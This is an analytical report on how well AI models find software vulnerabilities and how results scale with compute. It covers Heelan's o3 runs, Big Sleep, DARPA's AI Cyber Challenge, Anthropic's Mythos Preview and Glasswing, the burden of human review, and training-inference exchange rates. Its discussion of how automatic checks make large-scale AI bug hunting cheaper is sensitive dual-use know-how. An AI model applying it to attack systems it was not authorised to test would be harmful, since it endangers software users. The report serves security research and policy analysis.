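*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes an early experiment with repeated attempts and no automatic check. Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of code from the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The code contained a vulnerability that Heelan had already found by hand. Heelan named the type of flaw to look for and asked the model to avoid false alarms. The model had no tools, so it could not run the code to check its findings.

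In 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw 8 times, reported no flaw 66 times and raised 28 false alarms. These published counts add up to 102, so either at least one is slightly off or some runs were counted twice. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

At a success rate of 8%, ten runs have a 57% chance of finding the flaw, and thirty runs have a 92% chance. But thirty runs also produce about eight false alarms, or 3.5 for each correct report. A majority vote would not help, because the most common answer was that the code had no flaw. Heelan could pick out the correct reports only because he already knew the answer.

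Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. Each run processed almost four times as much input as before, but the extra compute went into reading more code rather than examining the same code more thoroughly. Among the other reports, Heelan noticed a similar, previously unknown vulnerability. Heelan puts the ratio of useful reports to noise in this test at about 1 to 50.

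In a reply to a reader, Heelan argues that even if 99% of the answers were nonsense, that would be acceptable as long as there was a way to check them. Without one, someone has to read every answer.

### Google's Big Sleep

Big Sleep is an AI agent developed by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Google Project Zero (2024) announced the agent's first real-world discovery, an exploitable memory error in the database engine SQLite. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day.

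According to Willison, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, the agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the developers fixed the flaw before it reached a public release. Willison emphasises that language models are well suited to finding variants of earlier flaws. Looking for variants narrows the search, so a success is weaker evidence that a model can find flaws without such a lead.

SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* reports that Google's researchers tried traditional fuzzing and could not find the flaw that the agent had found. A single flaw is not enough to show which method finds more for the same amount of compute. Google does not appear to have published how many runs the discovery took or what it cost.

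In 2025, Big Sleep found another SQLite vulnerability, with help from Google's intelligence on attackers. Google Cloud believes this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly stop attackers from exploiting a vulnerability. But Google refused to explain how, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much the agent contributed and how much the intelligence did.

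### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA organised the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and repair vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects.

For the final, DARPA planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code, so the share of planted flaws found can be calculated. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the seven finalists together found 54 of these flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). DARPA has also published figures of 86% and 68%. These match the same counts divided by 63, the number of challenges in the final according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

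The finalists also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted, 6 in C code and 12 in Java. Maintainers independently found and fixed one of the C flaws at about the same time. The teams supplied fixes for 11 of the Java flaws. Three of these fixes had no input demonstrating the flaw, so the evidence for those three is weaker. DARPA withheld details of the real flaws while the teams reported them to maintainers.

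The final round cost $359,000, including $82,000 for 1.9 million requests to language models. DARPA's most quoted figure is about $152 per successful task. A task could be demonstrating a flaw, repairing it or assessing a report about it, so this is not the cost of finding a new vulnerability. At that rate, $359,000 would pay for around 2,400 successful tasks, far more than the number of different flaws.

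The total comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, planted and real, including the cost of repairs. This figure is easier to compare fairly with the bounties companies pay for new vulnerabilities, which DARPA says range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. One team would probably have paid less per flaw, because seven teams were searching the same code.

The results do not show how much extra compute would have helped. Cybersecurity Dive reports that each finalist had four hours of cloud computing time, and DARPA did not repeat the test with different limits. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, reports that the system made over 100,000 model requests and cost $181 per competition point. If it made close to 100,000 requests, it used much less than an equal share of the 1.9 million. But the teams' systems differed in many ways, so comparing them cannot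 isolate the effect of compute.

The finalists later searched more real software for vulnerabilities to earn a share of a $1.4 million prize fund. They had found 83 by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The prizes capped each team's earnings but not its compute.

### Mythos Preview's first searches

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's researchers spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to search for vulnerabilities, mostly in open-source software. They concentrated on memory errors, partly because sanitizers can confirm them. This check had produced no false positives on the video library FFmpeg by the time of their report. In an earlier search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 reported bugs were real.

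Carlini and colleagues reported costs for two targets. About 1,000 runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. Those runs revealed a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and revealed a 16-year-old flaw and several other important vulnerabilities.

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues stress that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. The total for all runs is a better guide to the cost of searching. It comes to several hundred dollars per OpenBSD finding before human review. The 1,000 runs concentrated on different parts of the code, so they are not repeated attempts at the same task.

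In a separate test, the researchers ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, compared with 595 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten targets, which neither older model did. This is evidence that a newer model finds more crashes in the same number of runs, but the cost of a run may differ between models.

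Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the vulnerabilities because they had no patch yet. For some, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check whether it matches the hash. Until then, the hash shows only that Anthropic has written something down, not that the finding is correct.

### Project Glasswing

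Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders early access to Mythos Preview. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits (*Project Glasswing*, 2026), though the partners may have used less. The project started with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic announced about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Claude Opus 4.6. Without knowing how much compute each search used, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the better model.

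Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Outside security firms reproduce many of the findings and judge whether they are valid, while others go straight to maintainers, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for Mythos Preview and other Claude models as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
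| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without the same review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the reviewed findings valid. This percentage may not apply to the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes reviewing the candidates that seem most serious. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), valid findings also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, so some would not lead to a new repair. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of each other.

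Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported findings. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of valid findings. But patches take time, so the 12% understates how many of the reports are useful.

Garrity (2026) checked the public records for VulnCheck in about September (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 patched findings, but its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. The ledger also had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's percentage of valid findings. Those entries are weak evidence of false alarms, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and publishes a new hash. The mismatch in patch counts is a more serious problem for anyone trying to verify the results.

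The model's severity ratings are less reliable than its judgments of whether a flaw exists. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. In May, of the 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity later compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

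### Epoch AI's review

In June 2026, Epoch AI examined the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview was a major advance. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting vulnerabilities.

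The evidence on discovery was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of published high-severity and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing had also greatly increased the money available for searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending, so Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was on a fixed budget.

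Two other pieces of evidence suggested that earlier AI tools were already good at finding vulnerabilities. First, the security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a whole program. Second, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data over the internet. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview found better issues than earlier tools had.

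Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding vulnerabilities may be that it reports fewer false positives and judges severity better. The high share of valid findings supports the claim about false positives, but the maintainers' ratings that Garrity collected cast doubt on the claim about severity.

There is also some evidence of a gain in discovery itself, such as the larger number of crashes in the test with one run per starting point. Epoch AI cites another private Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview triggered a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for the newer Mythos 5. These tests cover flaws that cause crashes in open-source projects, so the gain may differ for other kinds of flaws.

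Later results from curl weaken the argument that earlier tools had left little to find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 more vulnerabilities found through a community effort. In November, Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's new scanning service had sent the project 45 more reports. An Anthropic researcher using the scanner also found a high-severity flaw, which Stenberg calls one of the worst in curl in a long time. By November, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Mythos Preview's single finding in May was therefore a poor indicator of how many flaws remained. Anthropic has not said which model the scanner uses, so the later findings could reflect a better model, more compute or both.

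In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge its data. There are good reasons to keep unpatched flaws secret, but Anthropic could publish the number of tokens used for each set of findings without revealing any flaw. That would address much of Epoch AI's uncertainty about spending.

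### Which searches varied compute

Only searches that compare results at different amounts of compute can measure inference scaling. Heelan's 100 runs come closest, because they all used the same task, model and code. We can use them to estimate how the chance of finding one known flaw rises with the number of runs, but not how many unknown flaws a larger search would find.

None of the large projects has published a comparison of this kind. Big Sleep's announcements describe single discoveries. The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge used different systems, and the contest's semifinal and final, held a year apart, used different code. Anthropic's test compared models on 7,000 starting points, with one run from each. The OpenBSD search and Project Glasswing used a lot of compute, but Anthropic has not published how the number of findings grew with spending.

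The total for a finished search is a poor guide to the return on further spending. In a hypothetical example, a program has 10 flaws that each have a 10% chance of being found in a given run, and 90 that each have a 0.1% chance. Each run costs $20 and covers the whole program.

| Runs | Total cost | Expected number of different flaws | Average cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 | 7.4 | $27 |
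| 100 | $2,000 | 18.6 | $108 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 66.9 | $299 |

The last 900 runs cost about $370 for each additional flaw, more than the average of $299. A search of another program could find 67 flaws in the first 100 runs and none in the next 900. The totals would be the same, but spending another $20,000 would probably be worthwhile only on the first program.

To measure the return on additional spending, researchers would have to run the same model repeatedly on one version of a program and publish the number of distinct confirmed flaws after each stage of spending. They would also have to review the findings from every stage with equal care. Otherwise, the count could level off because reviewers had fallen behind.

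### The cost of human review

The cost of a confirmed vulnerability includes review as well as compute. Suppose a $20,000 search produces 200 reports, 40 of them genuine, and a reviewer spends two hours on each report at $100 an hour. Review costs $40,000, bringing the total to $60,000, or $1,500 per genuine finding. Halving the price of compute would reduce this to $1,250, while an automatic check that removed 150 false reports before review would reduce it to $750.

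Anthropic's figures show the same bottleneck. Between Garrity's count and the November update, the number of candidates grew by about 11,800, while patched findings grew by 208. Anthropic calls human review the step that limits the rate of disclosure. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5 likewise found that people still had to direct the models and validate their findings.

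Maintainers have to read reports from many searches at once. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, July 2025) estimated that about 20% of the security reports sent to curl that year were low-quality AI output, and that only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. At that rate, the maintainers had to assess about 20 reports for each vulnerability.

Even a short list of plausible findings can take hours to check. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the curl team spent several hours on the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in Mythos Preview's first report on curl. The team accepted only one. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

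By November 2026, worthless reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg writes that since the spring the problem has been "high volume, high quality". AI has played some part in all of the hundreds of reports that curl received in the last few months. The reports often include a good demonstration of the flaw, but they are very long, and the models are still poor at distinguishing a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

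The curl team accepted 5 of the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner as vulnerabilities and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. Three described no bug, and one was completely wrong, with a suggested fix that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Thus 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The second figure partly reflects curl's recent move to stricter requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities.

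Correct reports also create work, since somebody has to write, test and release the fixes. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

In October 2026, curl began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly so that more volunteers could help assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws, but he sees no way to avoid it given the number of reports the project receives.

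## Comparison with mathematics and coding

Researchers have studied inference scaling more systematically in mathematics, coding and games than in searches for vulnerabilities. How far their results apply to cyber offense depends partly on how similar the success checks are.

### What each check can miss

Machine-checked proofs face the strictest check. The solver writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. A proof that passes is valid, but it may not prove the intended claim if someone mistranslated the problem into the formal language.

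Many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. On FrontierMath, the solver submits a short program that returns an answer, and a second program checks that answer. A solver can get the right answer by faulty reasoning or a lucky guess. McFadyen and colleagues excluded the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam because a model that can submit repeatedly could find the answer by guessing.

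The table compares these two checks with unit tests, flags and crashes:

| Check | What a false pass looks like | What the solver sees while working |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A valid proof of the wrong statement | Each error that the proof checker finds |
| Numerical answer | The right number from a guess or faulty reasoning | Nothing about the final answer, unless the evaluator gives feedback |
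| Unit tests | A program that fails on a case the tests omit | The results of its own tests and any that the evaluator shares |
| Flag | The right string without the intended attack | Usually a string in a recognisable format |
| Crash | An input that triggers a different flaw | Whether the vulnerable version crashes, but not whether the repaired one does |

The feedback a solver gets on cyber tasks is more like the feedback on proofs and coding than on problems with numerical answers, because an agent can act on the target and observe the response.

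False passes seem to be more common in cyber. McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models regrade a sample of answers to Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 163 answers that the original grader accepted, only one was wrong. In the CyberGym audit, 7.7% of the passing inputs missed their target, and in the CTF-ABACUS audit, 16.2% of the flags were unsupported. But the cyber audits examined how the agent reached its result, while nobody examined the reasoning behind the exam answers.

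Checks also differ in whether someone has to know the answer in advance. A numerical check needs the correct number, so it works only on problems that somebody has already solved. A proof checker can also verify proofs of open problems, and a sanitizer can detect flaws that nobody knew about. The closest mathematical counterpart to searching for new vulnerabilities is therefore searching for new proofs, rather than solving benchmark problems with known answers.

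### Seven benchmarks under similar rules

McFadyen and colleagues published the most direct comparison between these fields in June 2026. It covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven. On the five benchmarks outside cyber, they tested six models using the same agent software, and each model had five attempts per task with feedback and five without. The cyber results came from AISI's earlier tests, which had similar rules and covered ten models on CTFs and five on The Last Ones.

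Two of the benchmarks test software skills. TerminalBench tests agents on command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro tests them on repairing real software projects. FrontierMath covers mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge in many subjects, and HealthBench covers medical conversations.

For each of these five, the researchers compared the score at a budget typical of published evaluations with the score at the largest budget they tested. Published evaluations of the two software benchmarks limit time or steps instead of tokens, so the researchers used their own runs to convert those limits to tokens and took the top of the typical range as the starting budget. The last column of the table below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

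| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

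FrontierMath and TerminalBench showed similar gains per tenfold increase in budget. The total gain on FrontierMath was nine times as large, but its budget grew tenfold, while the TerminalBench budget grew by only 37%.

The last column doesn't rank the benchmarks fairly either, because it compares different parts of their curves. Most curves flatten eventually, so a benchmark measured from a large starting budget may already be past the steepest part of its curve. A model can finish an exam question with 64,000 tokens, but an agent repairing a large program has barely begun by then. The TerminalBench figure is also extrapolated from a small and uncertain gain.

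AISI's summary of the research reports gains over a more similar token range. Between 1 and 10 million tokens, performance rose by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks, although Humanity's Last Exam was limited to 5 million. These are probably relative increases, since the 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is a relative increase of about 23%. Coding therefore benefited about as much as mathematics over this range.

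The mathematics result is also imprecise. McFadyen and colleagues report a gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points on only 12 FrontierMath problems, which means that the average model solved about 1.4 more of them.

No comparable gain from a typical budget is reported for cyber, where all ten models were still improving on the CTFs at 50 million tokens. All six models on TerminalBench were also still improving at 10 million tokens. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

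On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, the later version of Mythos Preview, had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

The CTFs thus had a higher limit than any of the five benchmarks outside cyber, and it was still too low to show where the gains end. The higher limit does not mean that cyber benefits more from each extra token, because the CTFs may include longer tasks or more tasks just within the models' reach.

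Progress between generations of models also differed by field. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the oldest and newest models' chances of solving a task of average difficulty at least twice. The newest model's chance was higher by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the CTFs, 25 on TerminalBench and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest on the CTFs, 61% on TerminalBench and 78% on SWE-Bench Pro. Too few FrontierMath problems met this condition for an estimate. The cyber tests used a partly different group of models, which may explain some of the difference between cyber and the other fields.

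### Feedback and separate attempts

McFadyen and colleagues also studied how the models used their tokens. In the table below, the first two result columns show how many percentage points models gained by submitting more answers after their first. The last two compare one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. A task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Benchmark | Resubmission, no feedback | Resubmission, with feedback | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
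|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, it mainly reduced the number of submissions needed. The models achieved 90% of their gain by the fifth submission with feedback and by the fourteenth without it.

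The results without feedback are somewhat generous, because a run earned credit if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. A user without a checker would not know which answer to keep. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

Splitting the token budget across several attempts helped most on the two benchmarks without tools, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts did better than one once the total budget exceeded about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath and the two software benchmarks, ten attempts did better only near the largest budgets. Three of the six models did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting.

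The large HealthBench gain may be partly an artefact of noisy grading. A language model graded the answers, and the differences between its scores and those of stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but this doesn't hold when only the best of ten scores counts, rather than the average. An answer that deserves a score 0.24 below the pass mark would pass by luck about 16% of the time. Among ten such answers with independent errors, at least one would pass about 82% of the time.

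Neither analysis included the cyber tasks, so it is unknown whether ten attempts of 5 million tokens would solve more of AISI's CTFs than one attempt of 50 million. On The Last Ones, if a budget of 100 million tokens had been split into ten equal attempts, all ten would have failed, because no model completed that attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's summary.

### Does usable feedback explain the differences?

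McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the subject matters less than whether a task lets the model use extra tokens productively, for example by searching, revising, using tools or checking its work. In its summary, AISI emphasizes checking more but leaves the explanation open. If the gains depend on feedback, changing the feedback should change them even when the subject stays the same.

In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) compared several strategies on 15 hard coding tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4 and the same token budget for each strategy. Gains from longer reasoning levelled off. Repeated sampling levelled off at 86.7% of tasks solved, even though the researchers used the tests to pick out any correct program. Agents that ran the tests and revised their code kept improving, and the best version solved all 15 tasks in each of three runs.

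This is good evidence for the feedback explanation, but it comes from only 15 tasks, so 86.7% means 13 tasks. The agents also had an unusual advantage because they revised their work using the same tests that determined their scores. A programmer working on a new feature rarely has such a complete set of tests in advance.

The kind of feedback mattered too. On coding errors, test results were far more efficient than a model's criticism of its own code, and a linter, which inspects code without running it, did not help. When Li and Shi applied the method to slides, a model that looked at screenshots made the layouts worse, while exact measurements of the layout improved them. They conclude that feedback helps only with faults it can detect. This limit also applies to sanitizers.

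Other results do not fit the explanation as well. On Humanity's Last Exam, models with neither tools nor feedback still gained 8.3 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, though some of this gain came from having more chances to submit a correct answer. FrontierMath scores rose by 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 points without it, but the models could run calculations, which gave them some feedback in both cases.

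HealthBench poses the opposite problem for the explanation. In the feedback condition, models received a score for each answer, which is more informative than being marked right or wrong, but they gained only about half a point from the larger budget. The feedback did not show which parts of an answer had lost points, so it may have been hard to use.

Feedback alone also does not easily explain the difference between attack and defence in *Beyond Success Rate*. The agent received a hint, where available, after each wrong answer to a defensive question, yet extra spending still helped less on average than on Cybench. Memorised answers could explain this difference, so it is only weak evidence that the subject affects how much extra spending helps.

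Finally, feedback is useful only to a solver that can learn from it. On the open-ended problems in *When Agents Slow Down*, a program scored every submission, but the agents' progress still slowed. The researchers measured progress in Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. If one agent makes n independent attempts and an equally good agent makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best. The first agent's odds of winning are therefore n to m, so making ten times as many attempts is worth exactly 400 points.

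At the largest budgets, all four agents were gaining less than this. On a programming contest problem where the same program scored humans and agents, the ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook both agents in the comparison. Because the scoring was the same, the difference was probably in how well the humans and agents learned from their earlier work.

When progress slows in this way, an intermediate number of attempts can be best. On one packing puzzle with a total budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions had a 264-point advantage over a single long session, which corresponds to finding the better solution about 82% of the time. Their advantage over ten short sessions was 355 points, or about 89% of the time.

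### Exchange rates between training and inference

The training–inference exchange rate is the amount of extra inference compute needed to keep performance the same after a given cut in training compute. Researchers usually state it in factors of ten. The rate matters for proposals to restrict AI by limiting training compute, because a model below the limit might match one above it by using more inference compute.

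Jones measured how training compute substitutes for search during play in Hex on a 9×9 board. Ten times as much training compute reduced the search needed to play equally well by a factor of about 15, until the search covered only a single position and could shrink no further. The largest search covered 512 positions, so at this rate search could replace at most a factor of about 200 in training compute.

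In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson studied several methods of trading training compute for inference compute and vice versa, including repeated sampling and longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each method can save around one order of magnitude of one kind of compute if the other kind grows by somewhat more than one order of magnitude. For the programming system AlphaCode, they estimated that using 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute, through repeated sampling, could replace one order of magnitude of training compute.

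They expected inference compute to replace much more training compute on tasks where results are easy to check and failures do no harm. On these tasks, six orders of magnitude more inference compute might replace three orders of magnitude of training compute. This two-to-one rate is worse than AlphaCode's, but the substitution can continue over a wider range of compute. They mentioned hacking as a possible example of a task that is easy to check, but gave no estimate specific to it.

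Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites Jones, as well as Villalobos and Atkinson, for the estimate that increasing inference tenfold often helps as much as increasing pre-training by 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude. It restates their findings without independently confirming them. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* adds that the two kinds of compute can be traded off only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, adding more of one makes up for less and less of the other.

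The most recent estimate, from the post *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), is 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training. It is based on public benchmark results. In the post's example, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300.

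But 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. A rate of 1.4 would require about 2.8 million tokens. The discrepancy grows with larger cuts in training. If the rate stayed constant, making up for a thousandfold cut would take about 3,000 times as many tokens at 1.16 and 16,000 times as many at 1.4.

The corrected figure is close to Jones's, but this may be a coincidence. Jones used one training method throughout and measured compute directly. Ruiloba Portilla compared the ten best results at each level of training and inference compute, so the models come from different developers and may differ in much besides training compute. For most closed models, training compute is an estimate.

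Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. Models with less training compute are often smaller, and smaller models use less compute per token. For example, if the less-trained models were about a third of the size, 14.4 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as much compute. The exchange rate would then be about 0.7 orders of magnitude instead of 1.16.

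### Uneven gains across benchmarks

A single exchange rate is useful only if it applies to many tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model was trained with about nine times as much compute. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more.

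The larger model tended to have the advantage on harder benchmarks, possibly because the smaller one could already do most of the easier tasks. These comparisons use only two reasoning settings per model, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But if a larger model gains more from extra tokens, the smaller one falls further behind as both budgets grow, and the gap between them can't be expressed as a fixed ratio of tokens.

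The answer format can also matter. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares models trained to reason at length with models trained to answer directly. At equal training compute, the direct models were more accurate at every scale tested. On reasoning-intensive tasks with open-ended answers, the reasoning models nearly matched, and sometimes matched, the direct models at equal inference compute. On multiple-choice tasks, the reasoning models wrote 10 to 15 times as much as the direct models and usually fell well behind them.

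A developer who expects users to make many attempts may also train a model differently. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) considers pre-training and repeated sampling together. As its title indicates, the best choice is then to "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more data than would be optimal if only training compute mattered. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt. The exchange rate therefore also depends on how the developer divides training compute between model size and data.

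Ruiloba Portilla's analysis leaves out repeated sampling followed by selection. This omission matters for cyber offense because a good automatic check makes that method especially effective.

### What may carry over from games

Hex is unusually well suited to inference compute because the search uses an exact copy of the rules, so it can try a move, follow the consequences and return to the same position. An agent has a similar advantage when it works on its own copy of the target, but not when it works on someone else's network.

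Jones trained each network only to play Hex, so all the training compute went towards the skill that the matches tested. A language model's training covers many subjects, so a tenfold cut in training compute might weaken its hacking and mathematics skills by different amounts.

In Hex, Jones could predict performance on larger, harder boards from results on smaller ones, and the predictions improved rapidly as the analysis included more board sizes. Each extra unit of board width raised the training compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold. Cyber tasks have no comparable measure of size. Human completion time is the nearest substitute, but Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which tasks a new model will be the first to solve.

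Jones did not assume that the Hex results would apply even to other games, and suggested that Hex's simple rules might explain why performance improved so smoothly. Among mathematical tasks, machine-checked proofs are probably the best guide to exploit development, because both allow restarts without penalty and have checks that return useful information.

### The missing exchange rate for cyber tasks

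There appears to be no published estimate of how much extra inference can substitute for training on cyber tasks. Zhuo and colleagues compared models before and after cyber training, but the trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. The results therefore do not show how many attempts would make up for the missing training.

AISI's finding that cyber success rises by about the same amount with each doubling of tokens is not an exchange rate either. A simple formula shows what is missing:

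score = a + b·log₁₀(training compute) + c·log₁₀(inference compute)

Here a, b and c are constants. A tenfold cut in training lowers the score by b points, and each tenfold increase in inference raises it by c points, so offsetting the cut requires increasing inference by b/c orders of magnitude. A plot of one model's score against inference tokens gives c but not b.

The token curve alone doesn't determine the exchange rate between training compute and tokens. Suppose a model gains 10 points from each tenfold increase in tokens. If a tenfold cut in training compute lowers its score by 12 points, offsetting the cut takes 1.2 orders of magnitude more tokens. If the same cut lowers the score by 30 points, it takes 3 orders of magnitude more.

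Comparing the curves of an older and a newer model does not solve the problem, because developers usually change the data, training methods and model design as well as the amount of compute, and they often keep that amount secret. Real curves also bend, and a less-trained model may level off below the other model's score, in which case no amount of extra inference makes up the difference.

To measure the rate directly, researchers would need models that differ as little as possible except in training compute. They would run each model on the same cyber tasks over a wide range of budgets and find the budgets at which the models' scores match. The two gpt-oss models come close to being such a pair, since they share a developer and a release date, but Ruiloba Portilla's post includes no cyber results for them.
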